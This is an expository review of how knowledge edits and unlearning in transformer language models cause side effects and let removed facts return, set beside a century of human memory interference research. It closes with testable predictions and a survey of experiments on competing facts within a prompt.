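# Memory interference and the leakage of knowledge edits and unlearning in transformers

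## What are knowledge edits and unlearning, and how do they leak?

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a language model's weights, meant to replace one stored fact with another. Unlearning changes the weights, through further training or some other method, to remove chosen knowledge. Developers want both because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. An edit can correct an outdated fact, and unlearning can remove private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Qiu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) that an edit has a new answer as its target, while unlearning need not replace what it removes.

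Knowledge edits and unlearning both leak in two ways. A side effect is a change to a fact that the procedure should have left alone, and a recovery is the return of a fact that it should have replaced or removed. Psychologists have studied similar failures in human memory, called interference, for about a century.

### How a transformer answers a factual prompt

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A prompt contains the subject and the relation, and a model that has stored the fact completes it with the object.

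A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters that many editing studies use, has 48 layers. In language models like these, each layer first uses attention to add information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. A feed-forward block (or "MLP") then computes an update from that vector alone and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights used in all these steps, and they stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

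Two facts can interfere within a prompt, where attention has to separate them, or within the model's weights, when both are stored in the same ones. Edits and unlearning change the weights, so findings about prompts that contain many facts may not apply to them.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections inside GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to trace how the models produce an answer. They found that early feed-forward blocks first add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. For example, the vector for "Iron Man" favoured words such as Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Information about the relation then moves to the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, which they saw in about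 70% of predictions.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a different test in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and found evidence for the same blocks. They added noise to the subject so that GPT-2 XL lost the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought it back. At the last subject token, restoring a feed-forward output raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring an attention output raised it by only 1.6. They proposed that a middle feed-forward block works like a lookup table. In this account, the key vector is the pattern of activity that identifies a subject, and the value vector is the layer's output for that subject.

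This picture does not fit every model equally well. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed it for GPT models but found that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more to recall than the feed-forward blocks do. One of their three tests failed to show this, and they had to switch to a stronger intervention. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer on random facts and found that the subjects' input vectors held the facts, while the feed-forward block only selected among them. When they reset the input vectors suitably, the same block worked on entirely new facts without retraining. A commercial model may not store facts the way a one-layer network does, but the result shows that a lookup table is not the only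 workable design.

### What an edit does, and how researchers test it

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) sorts the mainstream editing methods into three families. Fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second network to predict the weight change. Locate-then-edit methods pick the layers thought to hold the fact and compute a weight change for those layers. ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, started this last approach and still serve as baselines.

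Suppose an engineer wants GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. With ROME, the engineer first runs a set of short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the activity at the last token in one middle layer to get a key. The engineer then searches for a value, which is an output that would make "Paris" the likely continuation if the layer produced it for this key. A penalty during the search keeps the model's general description of the Space Needle close to what it was. Finally, the engineer changes the layer's weights so that the key yields the new value, using a formula that disturbs the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

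Three tests then follow. Efficacy asks whether the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle" on the original prompt. The paraphrase test asks the same thing in other words, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?" The neighbourhood test turns to other subjects for which the old answer is true. Pike Place Market is also in Seattle, and there "Seattle" must still beat "Paris". Meng and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The scores are percentages of prompts passed:

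| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Almost any method can make the model produce the new sentence, but it is harder to make the edit hold under paraphrase without changing neighbouring facts. Plain fine-tuning changed the neighbouring facts, and a restricted version of it failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both and scored less than three points below the unedited model.

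These were single edits, however, and the scores depend heavily on how the edits are tested. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the test of unaffected knowledge uses an unrelated fact chosen at random. Every method appeared harmless on this test, which Meng and colleagues themselves called an insensitive measure of damage. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on efficacy and 89.7% on paraphrases, while ROME, applied one edit after another, scored 21.0% and 19.6%. *ALOE* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires an exact match with the new answer and checks whether answers to out-of-scope prompts stay as they were before the edit (locality). Under a long stream of edits, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all efficacy on CounterFact in two Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They retained more efficacy in Qwen3-8B, but ROME's locality there was at or below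 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Which changes are wanted

Some changes beyond the edited sentence are not leaks, because the edit implies them. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, its country should become France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of moving Rome from Italy to France, which should also change the country of the Colosseum. An edited model that left the Colosseum in Italy would contradict itself, even though the edit did not mention the Colosseum. The year the Space Needle opened does not depend on its city, so it should not change.

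Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of check. Four test what should follow from the edit: logical implications, two ways of chaining the new fact with other facts, and other names for the same subject. The other two test whether facts that should stay the same do so. For example, giving the musician Prince an additional sibling must not change his existing siblings or his mother. Three popular editing methods, tried on five models, performed poorly on most of these checks. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a similar gap for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method. The edited models often answered the edited question correctly but struggled to use the new fact in reasoning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) scores the ability to carry an edit over to related questions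 separately, as portability. A missed consequence is a failure of the edit, not a side effect, and an experiment that counts every altered answer as damage cannot distinguish the two.

### What unlearning does, and how researchers test it

Ideally, an unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set (the data to be unlearned) and performs as before on the retain set (the data on which performance should be preserved). Methods approximate this ideal in several ways.

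Gradient ascent runs training in reverse: it adjusts the weights to make the text of the forget set less probable. Used alone, it is destructive. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, point to a line in which Harry introduces himself. Penalising the word "Harry" there teaches the model little about the novels and damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched models under gradient ascent collapse into gibberish, because the method goes on pushing just as hard after the text has become improbable. A common remedy adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

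loss = −L(forget set) + L(retain set),

where L is the ordinary prediction error. Another version penalises any drift from the original model's output probabilities on the retain set.

Preference-style losses weaken the push itself. They borrow from the training that teaches a model to prefer one response over another, but use only the rejected response. For each item in the forget set, Zhang and colleagues minimise

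(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. Once p has fallen far below p₀, the loss is nearly flat and the push fades. As β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent.

A third approach retrains the model on generic substitutes. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 terms from the Harry Potter books with neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They estimated what a model that had never seen the novels might write by combining Llama-2-7B's predictions on the neutral text with a comparison against a copy trained further on the books. Then they trained Llama-2-7B to make the estimated predictions on the original text. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies"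 fell from 22% to zero, and scores on common benchmarks barely changed.

RMU, the unlearning method introduced with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), pushes the activations that hazardous text produces in a middle layer towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive nothing useful. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores lower on these questions and the same on general tests.

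For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. One of these authors is Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction. Suppose an unlearning request covers Montenegro and one other author. The forget set then holds 40 question-answer pairs, and the retain set holds the other 3,960.

For every question in the forget set, the forget-quality test computes the ratio between the probability of wrong answers (that Montenegro writes romance, say) and that of a reworded correct answer. It does this for both the unlearned model and a reference model trained only on the retain set. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The resulting p-value is the forget quality, and a value under 0.05 means that the unlearned model is still distinguishable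 from one never trained on Montenegro. Retained utility is the harmonic mean of scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, so one very poor score lowers it sharply. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when removing two authors. Some did with larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable.

### One example of each leak

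Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Editing with ROME left the model's answers about another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged, but editing with MEND had the side effect of changing Millikan's field to medicine too. The unedited model had wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer, so side effects should be measured against the model's earlier answers, whether or not those were true. Side effects can also reach much less related facts. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to other facts about the same entity from changes to seemingly unrelated facts with nearby internal representations.

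The Harry Potter experiment is an example of recovery. After unlearning, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. But Maini and colleagues cite later tests showing that the method had not completely removed the information. They also warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's top answer is wrong but the old answer is as probable as before. Researchers disagree about whether such facts are ever erased or only hidden.

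Most of the evidence on leaks comes from models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Baser and colleagues tested five editing methods on models of 1.5, 6 and 8 billion parameters, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives 7-billion-parameter models as the standard choice for two of the main unlearning benchmarks. The exceptions are not much larger. MEMIT's biggest test used a 20-billion-parameter model, and *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), a study of edits that hold only superficially, used one with 14 billion. Size may well matter, since Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled the consequences of an edit better.

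### Cues, targets and competitors

Psychologists describe retrieval with three terms that also apply here. The cue is whatever prompts retrieval, in this case the subject and relation in the question. The target is the answer that should be retrieved. A competitor is another stored item that the same cue tends to retrieve. After the Space Needle edit, "Paris" is the target and "Seattle" is the obvious competitor.

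A model contains competing answers even before it is edited. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, that respond to the relation and largely ignore the subject. These heads raise the probability of many possible answers at once, so "is in the city of" would make many city names more likely. Early results suggested that the heads ignore the subject less in larger models. Competing answers also appear in unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich observed that if training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry Potter's best friend, "Hermione" takes its place.

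In these terms, a recovery is a competitor becoming the answer to its cue again, and a side effect is a change made for one cue that alters the answer to another. Research on human memory offers many predictions about when each should happen. The network's geometry offers another explanation, since facts whose key vectors overlap share weights and should disturb one another for that reason alone. The question is whether the psychology predicts anything about edited and unlearned transformers that this geometry does not.

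## What did memory research find about interference?

Most evidence on interference in people comes from experiments in which volunteers memorise arbitrary word pairs, lists or short sentences and later try to recall them. Because the material is arbitrary, the experimenter can decide how many answers share a cue, how similar the answers are and in what order people learn them. Knowledge edits also vary in these ways, so the results can be used to make predictions about transformers.

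### A second answer to an old cue

The standard design, called A-B, A-C, uses two lists of pairs. The first list pairs each cue, A, with a response, B, and the second pairs the same cues with new responses, C. A volunteer might first learn to answer "happy" to the nonsense syllable DAX and then learn to answer "distant". A control group learns only the first list and spends the rest of the time on an unrelated task, such as crossing out digits. If the control group later recalls more B responses, the difference is retroactive interference. Proactive interference is the matching loss of C responses, compared with people who never learned the first list. A knowledge edit has the same form as this design because it keeps the subject and relation but changes the object.

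In *Interference theory*, a history of the field, MacLeod traces the first experiments to John Bergström in 1893. Bergström had people sort 80 cards into piles, then sort them again with the piles in new positions. Each card showed one of ten words or pictures. The second sort took much longer, and people often followed the old arrangement by mistake. When the second deck showed different pictures, people slowed down hardly at all, which ruled out tiredness as the cause.

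For decades, however, most researchers studied retroactive interference. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach had two students learn lists at various times of day, and found that they forgot far less over hours of sleep than over the same number of waking hours. New experience, more than time, seemed to cause the forgetting. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared many experiments that had tested people on a list a day after they learned it. The more lists people had learned beforehand, the less they recalled of the last one. Underwood concluded that earlier estimates of the normal rate of forgetting were perhaps three times too high, because the volunteers had nearly always learned other lists first. Kliegl and Bäuml (2020), in *Buildup and release from proactive interference*, suggest that proactive interference may be the most common kind.

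### Cue overload

Watkins and Watkins (1975) argued that earlier lists impair recall because a cue becomes less effective as more items become attached to it. They applied this general principle to a task in which people see three words, do something distracting for a few seconds, and then recall the words. If every trial uses names of fruit, recall gets worse from trial to trial. By the fifth trial, the cue "fruit" covers twelve earlier words as well as the three the person needs. When the words switch to animals, recall improves sharply.

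People may fail to recall words that are still in memory. Fergus Craik and two colleagues showed this in 1972 with three trials using names of outdoor games, followed by one using names of indoor games. Recall improved on the last trial for people who were told about the switch after studying the words, just before the test, but not for people who were never told. The hint came too late to change how they had stored the words, so it must have given them a cue that fewer words shared.

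Other experiments varied the number of words that shared a cue. Earhard, in *Cued recall and free recall*, used lists with between 1 and 12 words for each initial letter and gave people the letters as cues. People's recall was worse when more words shared a letter. Tulving and Pearlstone's 1966 experiment used lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. People recalled more words when they saw the category names, and the names helped most with long lists and small categories.

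*Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle* (Gardiner, 1983) found limits to the principle. In one experiment, 16 students memorised six words and then copied out 6 or 12 others, from either the same category or a different one. The principle predicts that copying more words will do extra harm to recall only when they come from the same category. The first two experiments supported the principle, but it failed when Gardiner varied how typical the words were of their category (a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich). The number of items linked to a cue is therefore not enough to predict recall, because the strength of each link also matters.

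The other weakness is that the principle can become circular. It does not specify which cue a person uses, so a researcher can explain any good memory performance by supposing that the person used a cue linked to fewer memories. This is less of a problem with language models, because an experimenter can fix the wording of the prompt and measure the key vector it produces.

### The fan effect and ACT-R's rule

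In a 1974 experiment, John Anderson found that people took longer to recognise a sentence when they had learned other sentences about the same person and place. Participants memorised 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person in the sentences appeared in one, two or three places, and each place held one, two or three people. Participants then judged as quickly as they could whether a sentence was one they had studied. The false sentences were new combinations of the same people and places. Participants took about 1.11 seconds to recognise a studied sentence whose person and place appeared in no other sentence, and about 1.36 seconds when both appeared in three sentences. Anderson called the number of facts attached to a concept its fan, and the slowing became known as the fan effect.

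With less practice, people also make more mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, showed 112 people 60 such sentences for five seconds each, then gave them two minutes of arithmetic and a recognition test. Accuracy was 91.2% at a fan of 1, 82.4% at 2 and 71.8% at 4. A logarithmic curve fitted the decline better than a power law, but three points are weak evidence for choosing between curves. The slope they report is also only about half what their discrimination scores imply, so the raw accuracies are safer to rely on.

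It is less clear whether fan limits accuracy when people have plenty of time. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) cites a 2012 experiment by Schneider and Anderson in which a higher fan slowed the rise of accuracy without lowering its final level. Data from 1977 did show a lower final level. An edited model is usually scored on its answer, not its speed, so a fan effect in people does not guarantee a measurable one in models.

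Anderson built the effect into ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. In ACT-R a fact becomes easier to retrieve as its activation rises, and activation depends partly on the strength of the link from each cue j to the fact i:

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

S is the maximum strength, and ln is the natural logarithm. The activation of the fact is then

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

where Bᵢ reflects how often and how recently the person has used the fact, and Wⱼ is the attention given to the cue. The attention weights add up to a fixed total, so more attention to one cue leaves less for the others.

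Suppose S is 2, and someone divides a total attention of 1 equally between the person and the place. The place occurs in only one sentence, so its link keeps the full strength of 2. The person occurs in one, two or four sentences. In ACT-R retrieval time is proportional to e⁻ᴬ, which gives these values:

| Fan of the person | Strength of the person's link | Activation, leaving out B | Retrieval time relative to a fan of 1 |
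|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 2.00 |

These times cover only retrieval, while a measured response time also includes reading the sentence and pressing a button. Each doubling of the fan lowers the link's strength by 0.69, so going from one fact to two weakens the link as much as going from 50 to 100. The ACT-R (2005) tutorial counts fan slightly differently, as the number of facts plus one, because it also links each concept to itself. The three strengths would then be 1.31, 0.90 and 0.39, and the second fact would weaken the link by 0.41 instead of 0.69.

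The logarithm reflects the probability that a given fact will be needed. If a cue has f facts attached, all equally likely to be needed, each has probability 1/f, and the logarithm of that is −ln f. Cao and colleagues explain that ACT-R treats memory as adapted to predicting which information a person will need. On this view, the fan effect occurs because a fixed amount of probability is divided among more facts, and the rule does not require the facts to damage each other in storage.

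### Does new learning weaken the old answer?

Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether retroactive interference weakens the original memory. John McGeoch, whose 1932 paper made interference the leading theory of forgetting, held that learning A-C leaves A-B at full strength. When the person sees A, the two responses compete and the stronger one wins. Sometimes the person says C when trying to recall B. At other times B and C block each other, or the person thinks of C, realises that it belongs to the other list and says nothing.

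If competition were the only cause, people who forget more of the first list should also give more second-list answers by mistake. Melton and Irwin tested this in 1940 by varying the practice on the second list, up to 40 trials. According to Delprato's *Short-term reductions in retroactive inhibition as a function of unreinforced recall* (1968), interference grew with more practice and then levelled off, but the mistaken answers first increased and then became much rarer. Melton and Irwin inferred a second factor, which they called unlearning. While people learn the second list, the old response still comes to mind, but it is now wrong and earns no reward, so it weakens, much as an animal stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

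One objection was that people who knew the second list very well might have become better at holding back its answers. Underwood tested this in 1950 by giving people eight seconds to respond instead of the usual two. The extra time should have let them reject C and still find B, but it did not reduce the interference. Melton and von Lackum had already found in 1941 that retroactive interference exceeded proactive interference after equal practice on both lists. This also supported unlearning in the psychologists' sense, which affects only the first list, whereas competition alone should hurt both equally.

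Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to remove competition between responses from the test. Their volunteers learned eight pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives until they got all eight right, then began a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Separate groups stopped after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials. Everyone then saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each, so a person who could think of both did not have to choose between them. The more trials people had spent on the second list, the fewer adjectives from the first list they could write down, and time alone could not explain the decline.

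Many psychologists took this as proof that the old associations weaken. Barnes and Underwood themselves thought people had lost the tendency to give the response rather than the response itself. Delprato's own experiment suggests that even their test missed some surviving memories. After 14 trials on a second list, some of his volunteers tried 12 times to recall the first list, without being told whether they were right. They then did better on a test like Barnes and Underwood's than people who took it immediately. Spending the same time on unrelated work made no difference, so the attempts must have brought back responses that had seemed lost.

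Learning a second list could also interfere with memory of the first when the two lists shared no cue words. Barnes, publishing as McGovern in 1964, proposed that people learn three links for each pair: from cue to response, from response to cue, and from the general setting to the response. A second list with new cues and new responses leaves the first two links alone but competes for the third. Her experiments largely confirmed this. In another experiment that Delprato describes, people forgot much less of the first list when its responses were adjectives and the second list's were letters. Editing a model could likewise affect facts about other subjects if the edit changes something those facts all depend on, such as how the model handles the relation.

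### Testing whether the old answer survives

If new learning only suppresses a response, the response might recover with time, as a trained animal's does after a period without reward. Underwood saw signs of this in 1948. Five hours after learning two lists in quick succession, people recalled more of the second. After two days they recalled both equally well, because recall of the second list had dropped while recall of the first had not. Psychologists call this effect spontaneous recovery, though here the first list gained only relative to the second. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting*, whether recall of the old responses also rises in absolute terms seems to depend on whether even older responses compete with them.

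Another test measures savings in relearning. If someone first needed 20 trials to learn a list and later needs 8 to relearn it, the savings are 12 out of 20, or 60%. Savings can reveal a memory that the person cannot recall. Practice makes people faster at learning any list, so the test needs a control. If the old memory survives, relearning the old answers should take less time than learning new answers of equal difficulty. *Interference and Forgetting* contrasts human memory with a computer's, where a new entry overwrites the old one. In people, out-of-date information usually remains recognisable and easy to relearn.

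If C merely wins the competition at A, people should be able to recall B when given a cue unrelated to C. *Does Retrieving a Memory Insulate It Against Memory Inhibition?* reports two experiments that tested this. People learned A-B pairs and then A-C pairs, and some then practised recalling the C responses up to 12 more times. The interference still appeared on a final test that used new cues for B. Extra study of the A-C pairs, without recall practice, did not produce this wider forgetting. Competition at A alone is hard to reconcile with these results, which suggest that recalling C suppressed B itself. A suppressed memory may still exist, however, so failure to recall B from a new cue does not prove that it is gone.

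### When similarity hurts

Müller and Pilzecker, who named retroactive interference in 1900, thought that it did not depend on how similar the earlier and later material were. Later experiments contradicted them. In 1920 Edward Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three more minutes on one of five tasks. Studying more four-digit numbers impaired recall considerably more than the other tasks did, which included multiplying such numbers, studying consonants and reading prose. *Interference and Forgetting* likewise concludes from the later literature that making an unrelated task more intense adds little or no forgetting, whereas making the task more similar to the original material adds a good deal.

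Errors also increase with similarity. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people wrongly accepted 8.2% of false sentences when the competing sentences were dissimilar and 23.1% when they were very similar. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) argue from their own memory tests that stored information about the material causes this kind of interference, and that a change of context alone cannot easily explain it. Context still matters, though, because Bilodeau and Schlosberg found in 1951 that people remembered a first list better if they learned the second in a different room.

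Similarity also helps learning, since practising the same pair again improves memory for it and is the most similar second task possible. In 1949, Charles Osgood tried to resolve this paradox with a three-dimensional surface. Its two horizontal axes represent how similar the cues are and how similar the responses are, and its height shows whether one list helps or harms the other. If the cues have nothing in common, the height is zero whatever the responses are. If the cues are identical, the surface is highest when the responses are also identical, then slopes down through zero to its lowest point when they are opposites. Cues that are similar but not identical produce smaller effects in the same direction.

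For the Space Needle edit, the surface predicts harm to other facts with similar cues and different answers. "Pike Place Market is in the city of" resembles the edited prompt, but its answer is still Seattle, so training on Paris should shift the model's answer toward Paris here too. A question about the boiling point of water has little in common with the prompt and should be safe. If Pike Place Market were also edited to be in Paris, the two edits should help each other.

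The surface is only a rough guide because it leaves out the link from response back to cue that McGovern studied. Its axes were also hard to measure, and Robinson came to doubt that anyone could quantify similarity well enough to study its effects. In a transformer, researchers can calculate the overlap between two key vectors, which allows a stricter test than was possible with people.

### Why experts are not slow

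If the fan rule always held, a historian who knows hundreds of facts about Napoleon would recall each one slowly. Smith, Adams and Schorr called this the paradox of interference in 1978. They had people learn either unrelated facts about a person or facts that fitted one theme. For example, the facts that someone broke a bottle and did not delay a trip fit the theme of christening a ship. Additional facts slowed recognition when they were unrelated, but hardly at all when they shared a theme.

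Part of the advantage came from the choice of false statements in the test. Reder and Anderson showed in 1980 that the slowing returned when the false statements also fitted the theme. People had apparently been checking whether a statement suited the theme instead of retrieving the exact fact. A general impression is often all an expert needs, but it isn't enough to distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one. Tests of edited models have the same ambiguity when the wrong answers are easy to rule out.

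Some knowledge still seems to interfere less even when people need the exact fact. In 1991 Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks found a smaller fan effect for locations than for objects. *Differential fan effect and attentional focus* (Sohn, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) cites this result as background. Radvansky and his co-workers proposed that people can imagine several objects in one room as a single scene, but need several scenes for one object in several rooms. Anderson and Reder instead proposed that people give the two cues different amounts of attention, which the W terms in ACT-R can represent. Radvansky replied to them in *The Fan Effect* (1999). On the scene account, the relevant fan is the number of separate units in memory, so integrating facts reduces it, whereas on the attention account every fact still counts but the cue carries less weight.

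Practice also helps to explain why experts are quick. In the worked example above, raising a person's fan from 1 to 100 would lower activation by half of ln(100), or about 2.3. In ACT-R, B grows roughly with the logarithm of how often someone has used a fact, other things being equal, so using each fact ten times as often would cancel the loss. The same calculation matters for tests on language models, because famous subjects have more facts attached to them but also appear more often in the training text. An experiment that compares famous and obscure subjects without controlling for frequency could miss a real fan effect or find a false one.

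### Predictions for transformers

The predictions below concern facts stored in a model's weights, so a similar pattern among facts in a prompt would not confirm them.

1. Edits should fail more often as the fan of the subject rises. A subject with many facts gives each of them a weaker link, so the new answer should be harder to establish and less reliable under paraphrase. ACT-R's rule also predicts the shape of the decline, with each doubling of the fan costing about the same. Facts that form an integrated whole should be a partial exception. The prediction is wrong if success stays level or improves as fan rises, among subjects whose old facts the model knew equally well.

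2. Side effects should grow with the similarity of the cues, not with the amount learned. "Amount" here means the quantity of unrelated material, since more practice on a competing answer did increase interference in most of the experiments on people. The harm should also be greatest where similar cues need different answers. It would count against the prediction if, with the number of edits held constant, distant facts suffered as much as close ones. So would damage that depended only on the number of edits or the size of the weight change.

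3. Later edits should hurt earlier ones, especially when they share a subject or relation. In people retroactive interference exceeds proactive interference soon after learning, so an early edit should lose more from the edits that follow than a late edit loses from those before it. If early edits survived a long series as well as they survive alone, the prediction would fail. It would also fail if the same amount of training on unrelated text did equal damage, because that would point to general wear on the model.

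4. Facts lost to competition should return under other cues or relearn fast. Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a model whose weights stay fixed between prompts, and the nearest equivalent is a return after further training on something else. The result to set against this prediction is a fact that no other cue can retrieve and that takes as long to relearn as it would in a comparable model that had never learned it. A recovery, on the other hand, would show that some of the fact had survived, but not whether competition or incomplete weakening had hidden it.

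5. Strengthening some facts of a group should weaken the rest. The idea comes from retrieval-induced forgetting, in which people who practise recalling "orange" as a fruit later find "banana" harder to recall. The test should ask for the answer openly, because Cao and colleagues note that strengthening some words on a list harms the others in free recall but generally not in recognition. The prediction fails if the unpractised facts hold steady or improve, compared with facts from groups that received no practice at all.

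## Do language models show interference between facts in a prompt?

Language models often confuse competing facts in a prompt. Experiments on this put all the facts in the prompt and don't change the model's weights. They are the closest equivalent to the list experiments done on people.

### Recalling the first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran the A-B, A-C design on 39 models. Each prompt covered 46 categories and gave each one between 3 and 300 successive values. For example, one line might pair "visual art" with impressionism and a later line with baroque. They shuffled the updates so that the same category never came up twice in a row. They then asked for either the first value of each category, which tests retroactive interference, or the latest, which tests proactive interference.

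With 3 presentations per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. Recall of the first values was still 96% at 50 presentations, then fell to 73% at 100, 46% at 200 and 25% at 300. Recall of the latest values fell to about 3%. All 39 models scored lower overall on the latest values than on the first, though the gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the human pattern. In people, however, retroactive interference is stronger than proactive interference only soon after learning, and the classic experiments did not pair one cue with 300 answers. The first values were also easier to locate than the latest ones, because they were together in the opening 46 pairs, while the latest values were scattered among updates to other categories.

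A fact's place in the prompt matters because models partly retrieve facts by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models find an item in a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied internal activity from one prompt into another, choosing prompts so that each possible way of retrieving the answer would produce a different word. With 20 items, the models relied on position at the start and end of the list. In the middle, the position signal blurred into neighbouring items and accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the model they examined most closely. A first value therefore has a clearly marked position in the prompt, which the latest value of a given category often lacks.

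The errors look like the result of competition between responses. When models failed to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were other values from the same category, and 43% were answers that gave no value. For first values, the figures were 46% and 51%. Fewer than 1% of errors were values that had never appeared in the prompt. McGeoch's theory of competing responses predicts both main kinds of error, since one response can replace another or the two can block each other.

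Chattaraj and Raj also argue that the two kinds of interference have separate mechanisms, because model size predicted recall of first values (R² = 0.49) but not of latest ones (R² = 0.06). This evidence is weaker, partly because the sizes of commercial models are estimates. The table of models gives GPT-4.1 and its "nano" version the same 1.76 trillion parameters. Some scores are also odd. For example, OpenAI's o1 has the same score for latest values as a model that answered everything correctly at 3 presentations and nothing correctly at 10 or more. Such a sudden failure may reflect a problem with the task or the answer format.

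### More updates, and instructions to forget

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had already tested recall of the latest value using 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each. Accuracy declined log-linearly, so each doubling of the updates lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Larger models declined more slowly, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that size makes no difference to proactive interference.

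More updates also make a longer prompt, so Wang and Sun tested prompts of a fixed length. Every prompt contained the same number of updates to all 46 categories, but the number of categories in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when asked to report two categories and below 5% when asked to report all 46. Length alone cannot explain this, and neither can cue overload, because each category had the same number of values in both cases. Wang and Sun infer that all the tracked categories share a limited capacity, similar to human working memory. Having to list 46 answers in one reply could also cause errors.

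Putting more items in a prompt can hurt recall even when no cue repeats. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B answered every question about a short story correctly when it saw one story at a time, but only about 75% when the prompt contained eight stories. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave 29 usable open models lists of pairs in which every cue had a single answer. Recall fell halfway to chance at between 3 and 24 pairs, and 24 was the highest value the test could register. A test of cue overload therefore needs a control prompt of equal length in which the cues do not repeat.

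People can set aside earlier material when told to forget it. Wang and Sun tested whether language models can do the same by inserting an instruction, late in the sequence, to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates, the instruction raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and wrong answers clustered around the values just before it. Asking models to state where the answer would be did not help, although they correctly said it was at the end.

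Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, consisting of a question about the current values, an invented reply and a new request. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. People improve similarly when a new category provides a cue that fewer words share. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), every earlier entry takes part in each attention computation and a standard transformer cannot switch selected entries off, which may explain the decline. An instruction to forget adds text to the prompt without removing the earlier entries.

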